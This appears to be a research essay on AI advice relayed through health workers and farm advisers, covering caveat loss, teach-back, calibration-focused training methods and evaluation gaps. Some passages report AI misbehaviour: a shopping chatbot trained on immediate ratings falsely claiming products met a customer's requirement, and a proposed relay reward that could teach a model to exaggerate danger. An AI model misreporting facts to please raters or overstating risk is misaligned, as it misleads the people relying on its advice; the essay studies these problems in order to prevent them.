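A feverish child cannot decide for himself how much each risk and benefit matters, so other people have to choose for him. A health service therefore has good reason to set firm rules for the most dangerous signs and to leave the less clear cases to the family and the worker. In contraceptive counselling, firm rules should cover only safety, for example when heavy bleeding after an injection means that a woman should see a doctor. They should not tell her which method to choose.

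### Letting the model speak for itself

If the family hears the model's own answer, nothing can get lost in retelling, and the audio can be played again when the father comes home. Some ASHAs liked the idea of playing AI audio to families for a different reason. They thought it would persuade the families.

Developers are already building services that farmers can use without an adviser. KrishokBondhu, which means "farmer's friend", is an experimental phone line for Bengali speakers in Bangladesh (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, *KrishokBondhu*, 2026). Software turns the farmer's spoken question into text and searches about 2,500 pages of farming manuals and textbooks. A small language model then writes an answer, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Experts rated 72.7% of the answers as high quality, 9.1% as moderate and 18.2% as poor. These percentages match 8, 1 and 2 answers out of 11, so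 the test may have been very small. The ratings also don't measure what farmers understood or did.

The sample answers show what an adviser would have added. One recommends 1 kg of urea per hectare as the first dose for onions, although growers commonly use well over 100 kg. An extension officer who checked drafts, as officers did in the Ghanaian pest service, would probably have noticed the discrepancy. Another answer, about a fungus on wheat, ends with a warning to read the instructions on the packet and use the correct dose. This is sensible for most people but useless to a farmer who rang a voice service because she cannot read.

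Ameen and colleagues instructed the model to acknowledge uncertainty, yet the three sample answers contain no doubt about doses or diagnosis. All three advise the farmer to contact an agricultural officer or expert. Ameen and colleagues consider such referrals a strength, but routine referrals are as uninformative here as in health advice. The answers are also a lot to take in over the phone. In a comparison with an older system, they averaged 692 characters against 87.

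A human adviser can also ask what the farmer has already tried, whether she owns a sprayer and what she can afford. Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English chatbot for Indian farmers, tries to do some of this automatically. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chatbot first works out what the farmer wants to know, then asks for missing details before it answers. For a question about onion pests, it asks for the state, the season, the seed variety and the dates of sowing and transplanting. The developers report that 97.5% of its answers were accurate.

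Asking first is better than answering at once, but the chatbot can ask only about what is on its designers' lists, which cover 25 kinds of question about grapes and 22 about onions. None of the published examples covers money, labour or debt, which determined the two neighbours' different planting thresholds in the monsoon example. When Krishi Sathi has low confidence in how to handle a question, it passes the question to a more general model. If the answer comes back in the same voice without comment, the farmer will not know that the software had low confidence.

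Mistakes in speech recognition are also harder to catch without someone who knows the subject. PATH describes a test of SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot for ASHAs, in which a Telugu-speaking health worker asked about vomiting in pregnancy. The software mistook *vanthulu* for *panthulu* and replied about vaginal discharge. The reply confused her, but a health worker can at least tell that it answers a different question. A frightened woman calling alone might think the two problems were connected.

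A telephone service can also keep the worker involved. In Nigeria, community health extension workers can dial a toll-free number from a basic phone and hear guidance from a language model called CHEWA, and they can still ask the family questions. PATH notes continuing concerns about the service's reliability and delays, and says that long-term evidence on the safety of voice tools in general is scarce.

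Some people have no good human adviser to turn to. Vijayvargia and colleagues cite a study of India's Kisan Call Centres, where farmers speak to human experts. The centres answered 93.9% of calls effectively in Punjab but only 45.7% in Gujarat, and 43% of the farmers surveyed said the advice had not solved their problem. An automated voice may clearly help someone whose call nobody answers, but it is less worthwhile for a family with a health worker sitting in front of them.

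### Helping the caveat survive

Several techniques might help caveats reach the listener when a person passes on an AI model's advice. The trials described here tested advice from people, not from AI models, so it is an inference that the techniques would also work for AI advice that a person passes on.

#### Asking the listener to explain

The best-studied technique is teach-back, in which the worker asks listeners to say in their own words what they heard, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies and judged the method effective in 19. In a strong trial of 408 patients with low health literacy at an American emergency department, those who did teach-back better understood their instructions on medicines, self-care and follow-up. Repetition seems to help. In a small study of 42 people with lung disease, 86% used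 their inhalers correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after a second.

The score of 19 out of 20 overstates the evidence for teach-back. Talevski and colleagues rated only four of the studies as strong and seven as weak, and 17 of the 20 came from the United States or Iran. In one study of people with diabetes, teach-back improved recall immediately but made no difference two weeks later. The review also counts *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, which tested the method on an Australian nurse phone line, as a success, although the gains in callers' confidence and knowledge narrowly missed statistical significance. The nurses in that trial had learned that teach-back does not suit every call, for instance when a parent has already decided to see a doctor and just wants to confirm the decision.

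A trial in China comes closer to the situation of a village mother. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health*, assigned 258 women with limited knowledge of maternal health to ordinary education sessions, with or without teach-back. The women in the teach-back group were more likely to breastfeed exclusively, attend their check-up 42 days after the birth and have the recommended vaccinations. They also had less acute mastitis, and their babies had less nappy rash. These changes in behaviour and health matter more than recall. But each of the three teach-back sessions was 10 to 15 minutes longer, so extra time with a nurse may explain part of the benefit, and an ASHA with a full round of visits may not have that time.

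Listeners don't always like teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found seven studies in which patients understood and remembered more with teach-back but were less satisfied, and in one study patients called it "condescending". The worker can avoid some of this dissatisfaction by presenting teach-back as a check on her own explanation. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of Teach Back curriculum for community health workers* (Holcomb, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) describes a course designed for workers like her.

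Teach-back has a more basic limit when advice is relayed, because the worker can check the mother's version only against what she herself remembers. If the worker has forgotten the sign to watch for, the mother can repeat everything she was told and still not know it. The worker should therefore have the model's answer in front of her while the mother speaks. Her choice of question also matters. If she asks "What did I tell you?", the mother will probably repeat the claim, but the mother can answer "What would make you take him to the clinic tonight?" only by giving the caveat.

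#### Protocols and job aids

A checklist or card, often called a job aid, spares workers from relying on memory. Many Ugandan workers forgot the newborn danger signs within a year, so a card listing them seems an obvious remedy. Researchers proposed a similar handout for farm advisers in Malawi. But workers don't always follow a protocol. Bisoffi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which health workers kept treating patients for malaria after a negative test.

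Counselling training can also help. *Training in Complementary Feeding Counselling of Healthcare Workers* describes a randomised trial in Lahore, Pakistan, that taught clinic staff to advise mothers on feeding young children. Within about two weeks of a visit, 62% of mothers whose health workers had the training recalled advice to give more varied foods, compared with 36% of the others. For advice to use a cup and spoon instead of a bottle, the figures were 55% and 31%. Mothers seen by trained staff still recalled more after 180 days. The trained staff may simply have given the advice to more mothers, so the difference does not prove that their explanations were more memorable. The result is much the same for a family, but a designer would need to know what caused the difference.

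#### Something to keep

A picture card or recording could help the mother after the worker has left, and could also reach the grandmother, who would otherwise hear the advice third-hand. But they may not understand it. *Measuring malaria diagnosis and treatment coverage in population-based surveys* compared what caregivers in Mali remembered with the treatment their children had actually received. Among caregivers whose child had been given the standard malaria medicine, the odds of reporting it were about a quarter as high for those who could not read as for those who were literate. When interviewers then let people identify the medicine from pictures, prescriptions or packaging they had kept, a large gap remained between those who could read a little and those who could read well.

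A family can use a recording without being able to read, but it can go out of date. "Watch him tonight", for example, is wrong advice by the third day of fever. A card that shows a child refusing a cup and a road to the clinic stays correct for longer, but it only helps if the worker has gone through it with the family and they know what the drawings mean.

The back of a printed sheet has room for the estimate and its source, in case a nurse at the clinic wants them. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* combined a one-page summary in plain language with a spoken explanation and teach-back. Beforehand, only 41% of patients fully understood the changes to their medicines, and immediate recall improved afterwards. Patients received all three together, so we can't tell how much the page contributed.

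#### Wording that is hard to separate

A caveat at the end of an answer is easy to leave out. If the model writes "It is probably viral. Give fluids. See a clinician if the child stops drinking", a hurried worker can stop after the second sentence and the message will still sound complete. The model could instead write, "Keep offering him water. As long as he drinks, you can watch him at home. If he stops, go to the clinic today." This version makes the caveat part of the instruction by tying it to something the mother is already checking, and each sentence leads to the next. The memory research behind the forecast experiments gives some reason to expect that this version is more likely to be passed on intact, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

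The model could also write two texts. One, for the worker, would give the 1 in 10 figure, the strength of the evidence and the questions that could change the advice. The other would be a few short sentences for her to read aloud in the family's language, so she would not have to simplify the answer in her head or remember its hedges. These sentences could include a reminder to ask about the cost of the journey. This would work rather like the on-screen reminders that made people mention reliability, except that the screen would show the words to say.

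Sehgal and colleagues warn that a system that scripts what an ASHA says may reduce her role to repeating generated advice. Their concern is with counselling, where a woman's reply can make the script irrelevant, and it applies less to a short warning about a sick child. Even then, the ASHA should be free to change the wording when she can see that the family cannot reach the clinic. A trial of the two-text design would have to record how often ASHAs read the warning as written and what they say when they change it.

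## How could a model be trained for relayed use?

A developer who wants intermediaries to keep a chatbot's caveats when they retell its answers can instruct the model to use suitable wording or train it to do so. Ordinary training prepares a model poorly for this because it rewards answers for how they look to the reader, but in relayed use someone else has to act on them.

### Why ordinary training discourages hedging

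Most chatbots go through preference training, in which raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. If raters tend to choose answers without "probably", the chatbot learns to drop the word, even where it was accurate.

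Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found this bias in a public reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a possible answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. In the comparisons used to train the model, raters showed a bias against doubt. They preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, but they did not favour emphatic texts.

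Readers treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 Americans, players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

Newer reward models have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the model from the earlier study and four others, including the top model in a standard ranking. A good reward model should prefer direct answers when they are right and hedged answers when they are wrong, but all five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites work that found a similar bias in a chatbot trained directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

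Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias. They found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct versions of the same answer, and removed it before the model produced its score. The corrected models scored direct wording higher when they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher when they had not. However, even a corrected reward model scores only the text it is given.

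Models also train on questions with checkable answers, where scoring only for correctness encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy that also scores the model's stated confidence, so that the model gets the highest expected score by reporting its confidence honestly.

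*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, in which the model can attach an "uncertain" marker to its answer. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns nothing with it. If p is the chance that the answer is right, adding the marker pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when p is below about 57%. A model that was 60% sure of a diagnosis would therefore earn more by leaving the marker out. For health advice, a developer might want the marker on any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. Keeping the other rewards the same, the penalty for an unmarked mistake would have to rise from 2 points to 13.5.

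None of these rewards depends on what happens after someone reads the answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a shopping chatbot, both trained with language models playing the customers and raters. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their requirement. In a test with 200 people, the two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, but 64% of buyers who used the first regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second. In one example, the first chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

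The gap between rating and outcome is wider when a health worker relays the advice. The health worker can rate an answer as soon as she reads it, but the mother she advises doesn't learn whether it was useful until that night or the next day, and nobody asks the mother for a rating.

### Rewarding what the reader comes to believe

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model on how its text affects readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated predictions about related questions.

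Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would show how much more common the first was. The original model then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, the model wrote a paragraph, and a program standing in for a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the program assigned to the true answer.

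The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that 10% of feverish children like the one in our example are seriously ill. A reader whose forecast is also 10% earns, on average,

0.1 × ln(0.10) + 0.9 × ln(0.90) = −0.33

The average falls to −0.47 if the message leads the reader to think the risk is 1%, and to −0.69 if it leads them to think 50%. The model therefore gets a lower average if its message reassures or alarms the reader too much.

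The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, on trivia questions. People who read its text made better-calibrated predictions than people who read text from a version trained only to be factual, and their predictions were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the gain carried over to science and biomedical questions, and calibration also improved in short biographies.

The style would be a problem for a health worker. One biography of a racing engineer has three different percentages in one paragraph, as well as several verbal hedges. In the forecast experiments, only about a quarter of retellers repeated a single confidence figure. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew, but a health worker should combine the answer with what she has seen of the child.

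### Rewarding what the listener accepts

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on whether a listener would accept an answer. A model playing the speaker wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and another playing the listener estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it did so poorly, so they blanked out the answer itself. The listener then had to judge mainly by the phrasing.

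They then ranked the results. The best were right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, which ranked equally. Rejecting a right answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. They trained the speaker on pairs of better and worse answers.

Five people then judged answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, before and after this training. Leaving out questions they already knew, they accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones before training, and 30 right answers and 17 wrong ones after it. The published counts allow a comparison using the measure of calibrated trust from the study of Rajasthan's health workers:

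before: 31/37 − 32/42 ≈ 8 percentage points

after: 30/37 − 17/41 ≈ 40 percentage points

In a test with a simulated listener, the chance that a right answer sounded more believable than a wrong one was 54% before training, 58% after training for correctness alone, and 74% after training with LACIE.

Part of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. In the simulated test, Mistral-7B gave no answer to about 25% of the questions after training, up from less than 1%. Declining is honest, but a worker in a remote village would also need to know whom to ask instead. The trained model's confident answers could also be rude. It added "Duh" after correctly giving the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

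The ranking also assumes that believing a wrong answer is worse than doubting a right one. But if a mother doubts the instruction to go to the clinic when her child stops drinking, the child could come to more harm than from a needless trip. A version for health advice would have to rank mistakes by their consequences.

### Matching the words to the model's own confidence

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used no listener and trained the model to choose hedges that match its internal confidence. They collected ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 trivia questions and counted, for each answer, how many of the other nine agreed with it. They used a table to convert agreement into a hedge, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, "very likely" for 80% to 90% and "certain" above that. Another model worked the hedge into the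 answer, and they trained the original model on the results.

The method takes little computing time. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half, on a single processor. One model's score for how well its hedges match its internal confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set of questions.

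A hedge can match the model's confidence and still mislead when someone repeats it. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model gave its best guess but labelled it "unlikely" because its other answers were spread across many names. If a model trained this way put malaria at 25%, ahead of every other diagnosis, it would write that malaria was unlikely, and a family might conclude that their child did not need a test. The model would also label a wrong answer "certain" if it gave that answer every time. The training may also fail to carry over from trivia to medicine, because Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given hedge shifts from one kind of question to another.

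### Adding the person in the middle

All of these methods cover only the first reader. The extension to relayed use proposed here combines parts of them and is not an established method.

The model writes a message m. An intermediary, simulated or recorded, turns it into a retelling m′. A listener hears m′ and takes an action a. If s is the true state of affairs, such as whether the child is seriously ill, and V is how well the action turns out in that state, then

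reward(m) = E[V(a, s)]

where E means the average over many cases, intermediaries and listeners.

Suppose the training case is the feverish child whose family would have to hire a boat. On the invented scale from earlier, taking a seriously ill child to the clinic adds 95 and a needless trip subtracts 20, so the family should stay at home unless the child stops drinking. Suppose 12 of 100 such children stop drinking overnight, and 6 of those 12 are seriously ill. If all 12 families went to the clinic, the total value would be 6 × 95 − 6 × 20 = 450.

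The model writes three answers to the same question, and ten simulated workers retell each one. Families go only if they have heard about the drinking. The numbers of workers who pass on the detail about drinking are also invented.

| Message | Workers who pass on the sign | Value per 100 families | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a virus. Give fluids." | 0 of 10 | 0 | −180 |
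| "It is probably viral. Give fluids. See a clinician if he stops drinking." | 4 of 10 | 180 | 0 |
| "Keep offering him water. As long as he drinks, watch him at home. If he stops, go to the clinic today." | 8 of 10 | 360 | +180 |

The training step makes the model slightly more likely to write messages like the last one, less likely to write messages like the first, and about as likely as before to write messages like the middle one. Because the reward depends on what the workers actually pass on, the model can learn that a condition survives retelling better than a hedge without being told. After thousands of updates on different illnesses, crops and families, it should learn habits of wording that apply beyond fevers.

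Another four of the 100 children are seriously ill but keep drinking, and none of these messages helps them. If a message also asked the worker to count the child's breaths, the worker might identify some of them, which would earn the model a higher reward.

In contraceptive counselling, the model should get a higher reward if, after the health worker's explanation, the woman can accurately predict how likely her periods are to change. This is the score that Band and colleagues used, applied to the last person in the chain. Rewarding the model when a woman accepted an injection would produce a more persuasive chatbot, and would count a well-informed woman's refusal as a failure.

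### What could go wrong

Recordings of real workers show only how they retold the messages they received. Training constantly produces new messages, so it needs a simulated worker to retell them. A language model in that role would probably remember more than a real worker does. If it repeats everything, the retold message is the same as the original, and the training prepares the model being trained for someone who reads its answer directly.

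A simulated worker may also use knowledge that a real worker lacks. The listener in *LACIE* did not reliably ignore its own knowledge, and a language model playing a health worker could similarly add a danger sign that the message left out. The message would then earn a high reward even though it would fail with a real worker. Before using a simulator, developers should check that it leaves out the same information people do when they retell a message. Given the economic forecasts from the retelling experiments, for example, it should mention reliability in only about a third of its retellings.

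Programming the simulator to delete a fixed list of hedges would not solve the problem, because the model could learn to use others. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, has a related weakness. To stop a model from hedging everything, it multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a quota that grows with the length of the description. It recognises hedges from a fixed list of phrases, so a model could avoid the penalty by using phrases that are not on the list.

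An average can also hide the workers who have the most trouble. Suppose nine in ten workers who read a message from the screen pass on its warning, but only three in ten who repeat it from memory do. If the two groups are the same size, this message gets the same average score as one whose warning six in ten workers pass on either way. A health service might prefer the second message, since its workers cannot always read from the phone.

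The benefits may not carry over to other languages, because the trivia questions behind these methods were in English and models' confidence is generally less well calibrated outside English. One advantage of the proposal is that the simulated worker can retell an English message in Hindi or Chichewa, so that the reward depends on what remains after translation. But a simulator that speaks textbook Chichewa would teach the model little about how a support agent in Malawi talks.

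A message that works well for the mother may also tell the worker too little. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to be understood in fewer words. When the models were rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener often misunderstood their messages. Rewarding success as well avoided this. In relayed use, even rewarding success in the household could teach a model to leave out the 1 in 10 figure and the evidence behind it, because the mother can act without them. The worker needs both to judge whether the advice suits this family. With the two-text design from the previous section, developers could reward the sentences for the mother based on what she does, and the explanation for the worker based on how well it helps her predict the child's condition.

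### Would exaggeration be dishonest?

The relay reward could also teach a model to exaggerate. Suppose a needless trip counts as a loss of only 5 for a family, so the child should go to the clinic today even at a 10% risk of serious illness. If 100 such families all went, the total value would be 10 × 95 − 90 × 5 = 500. Suppose also that the message "one child in ten like this is seriously ill, so go today" loses so much in retelling that only half of the families go, while nine in ten go when the message is "this child is in great danger, go now". The reward would be 250 for the honest message and 450 for the exaggerated one.

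The exaggeration gives the worker a false statement about the child, even if she tones it down and the mother ends up with roughly the right level of concern. The worker may use that statement for other decisions, such as which of two families gets the last seat in a car. If she reads the message aloud instead of retelling it, the mother hears the full exaggeration.

Exaggeration may also stop working. In another version of the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, the AI gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds, then worded its answers accurately. Players scored only 86% in the later rounds, compared with 98% for players who had instead seen five right answers with needless hedges. A worker who discovers that the chatbot overstates danger may likewise trust its next warning less, and a model that kept training on her retellings would then learn to overstate even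 more.

A model can make a warning harder to lose without saying anything false. It can put the warning first, repeat it, or tie it to something the mother is already doing. The line should fall at the worker's beliefs: emphasis is acceptable if she still ends up with an accurate idea of the risk. Developers can add this condition to the reward:

reward(m) = E[V(a, s)] + λ × E[ln f(s)]

Here f(s) is the probability the worker gives the true state after reading the message, and λ is the weight on her accuracy. Suppose the exaggerated message makes her think the risk is 50%. Her average score then falls from −0.33 to −0.69, a loss of about 0.37, while the exaggeration gains 2 points per family. The honest message scores higher overall if λ is above about 5.4 (2 / 0.37). The right λ would differ from case to case, so banning false statements outright may be safer than penalizing them.

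OpenAI's published rules also largely rule out such exaggeration. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people would include a mother who hears the advice second-hand, although only OpenAI, developers and users direct the model's work. An earlier version, the *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others".

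These rules are goals. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays OpenAI's statement that its present models do not yet fully reflect the new version. It compares the approach to Anthropic's, which also guides models with written principles, called a constitution. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and giving no help with difficult cases. Relayed advice can be a difficult case, because a full statement of doubt helps the worker but may make her retelling confusing.

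### Cheaper measures

A developer can tell the model in its instructions that a health worker will repeat the answer, perhaps hours later, to a parent who cannot read. This takes almost no work and could be in use the same day. The developer should also specify what to write, for example by asking for the two separate texts. Otherwise the model may simplify everything and drop the figures that the worker needs.

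Evidence on similar instructions suggests a modest benefit. In *MetaFaith* (2025), asking models to express uncertainty improved the match between their words and their internal confidence by up to 0.2 on the scale described above, and the best wording for the instruction varied by model. The model that Eikema and colleagues improved from 0.52 to 0.78 with training scored only 0.58 with an instruction. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty when rewriting text also helped but did not solve the problem. Explaining the task more clearly may not be enough either, because the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested still chose poor words for weak evidence when the prompt stated the sample size.

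The model could also ask who will receive the advice. A village health worker may be asking on behalf of a mother, about her own child, or to prepare for a training test, and each purpose needs a different answer. Asking takes an extra message, which matters where replies take minutes to arrive. A service could instead record the user's job once and ask only when a question is about a patient. OpenAI's new rules include guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend, which could support this approach.

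Fine-tuning on examples that workers have approved takes more effort but could teach the model local phrases and what nearby clinics can do. The extension officers in Ghana who correct drafts about pests already produce such examples. But approval, like any preference rating, can reward answers that people like even when they are wrong. The Rajasthan health workers strongly preferred the chatbot that told stories about fellow workers, and they followed nearly all of its wrong advice. Training a model on their favourite answers could make it more popular but also make workers less likely to question it.

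A better rule would be to keep an example only after a worker has checked it with a family. The worker would pass on the advice and then use teach-back. If the mother could name the sign to watch for and a clinician agreed with the advice, the message would go into the training set. The computing would take little time, judging by the 18 hours or so that Eikema and colleagues needed, but a few thousand such conversations would take much of the workers' time, and a health service should pay them for it.

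## How should relayed use be tested?

Most published tests of AI advice for health workers assess only the model's written answer or the worker's notes, not what the worker tells the person who would act on the advice.

### Where current tests stop

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Five language models answered the questions, as did a group of local general practitioners (GPs) and senior nurses. Senior doctors then rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, omissions and likely harm. They could not resolve their disagreements on 18 questions, which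 left 506.

Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 4.49 and 4.48. Gemini-2 beat the GPs by 0.83 points on average. Four of the models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and the fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a GP's, though consulting fees probably inflated the GP figure. All five models are now old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

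The raters preferred full, structured answers. They gave the clinicians' shorter answers good marks for avoiding irrelevant content and poor marks for omissions. But a health worker has to shorten a long answer before she can pass it on, and none of the 11 ratings measured what would be left afterwards or whether the original answer sounded as sure as it should have. The study did not include workers relaying answers or patients hearing them.

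For *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos, Nigeria, each wrote answers to 15 questions from women, first without AI and then with ChatGPT-3.5. The model was already dated when the study took place in March 2024. Clinicians rated the answers written with ChatGPT higher on all six measures, including accuracy and safety.

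Eight women without clinical training also compared 128 pairs of answers. They found the ChatGPT version easier to understand in 57.6% of comparisons and trusted it more in 60.0%. For answers by community health extension workers, the figures were 71.9% and 70.3%. Yet the ChatGPT versions were 60% longer and, by a standard readability formula, required about 13 years of schooling, compared with 12 for the others. Six of the eight women had degrees, and all were fluent in English. Munnee and colleagues point out that they did not assess comprehension. A woman can prefer and trust an answer without noticing its advice on when to see a doctor.

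Some studies involve real patients but don't pass the AI's advice on to them. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 Nigerian health workers examined patients during 660 visits, wrote care plans and revised them after feedback from a language model. For ethical reasons, the workers told the patients nothing about their health, and a doctor then examined and treated each patient independently. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

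PATH's study in Rwanda also keeps the model's output from the workers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations by community health workers and give transcripts to GPT-4, which decides whether to refer each patient. Panels of GPs then judge the model's decision and the worker's. Patients answer questions about being recorded, but not about what they understood. In *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), PATH promised results by September 2025, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The recordings could still be useful for research on relayed use, because they contain what workers tell families.

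*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which AI advice could reach patients through clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 officers at 16 Kenyan clinics. The officers worked with or without a language model that checked their notes. The model improved the notes, but treatment failed about equally often with it (2.2%) and without it (2.0%). Among the 826 patients who completed a survey, the two groups were equally satisfied.

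The CHEWA phone line in Nigeria, described earlier, also gives workers advice they can use with patients. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a trial with 100 workers and about 3,000 patient encounters. The trial includes a survey of the workers' satisfaction. The trial's results do not seem to be out yet either.

| Study | Could AI advice reach patients? | What researchers ask patients or other lay people |
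|---|---|---|
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | No | Nothing |
| Munnee and colleagues, Nigeria | No | Which written answer they prefer |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | No | Nothing about the advice |
| Menon and colleagues, Rwanda | No | How they felt about being recorded |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Yes | How satisfied they were, and whether the visit was long enough |
| PATH, Nigeria (CHEWA) | Yes | No questions about understanding in the announced design |

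This gap exists partly because researchers who are unsure whether a model is safe have good reason to keep its advice from patients. But they then cannot find out what patients would have understood. A relay test can avoid this problem by using imaginary cases and listeners who are not ill.

### What HealthBench scores

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, scores how models express uncertainty. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that add points to the score of the model's reply or subtract points from it. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the accuracy criteria also cover whether the reply signals uncertainty when the evidence is unclear.

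*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) includes an example in which someone asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points if it states that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may help mood but is not enough as a treatment on its own, and 7 for discussing the clinical trials without overstating them. Suppose a health worker reads a reply that earns all 15 points and tells a woman, "Saffron tea is good for low mood." The reply's score stays the same, although the woman has not heard that the tea is not enough on its own or what the trials found. A developer could use the same criteria to score a recording of what the worker says.

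HealthBench also separates uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where more context could have helped, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine was ambiguous and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A relay test should therefore describe each imaginary patient fully, or its scorers may disagree about what the listener should have done.

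A health worker who is with the patient can resolve some uncertainty that would otherwise be irreducible. *ClinAlign* (2026), which trains models on clinicians' preferences, treats uncertainty as irreducible if resolving it would require examining or testing the patient in person. That makes sense for a person typing alone at home, but when a health worker is present, a reply that only states its limits and recommends a clinician misses the chance to have the health worker examine the patient.

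The choice of test cases also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a critique by a Kenyan team, Mutisya and colleagues (2025), who argue that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases, builds in Western clinical assumptions and relies on expert opinion where stronger evidence exists. They propose a test based on clinical guidelines instead, but have not run one.

### Accurate models, less accurate users

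High scores for a model do not guarantee that its users will do well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of made-up medical cases. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

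When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than people who didn't use them. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people who didn't use the models.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users had left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message was incomplete in 16 of them. Users then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. By contrast, the nurses in Rwanda had rejected 1,534 recordings for faults such as missing information, so Rutunda and colleagues tested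 models on cleaner questions than a working service would receive.

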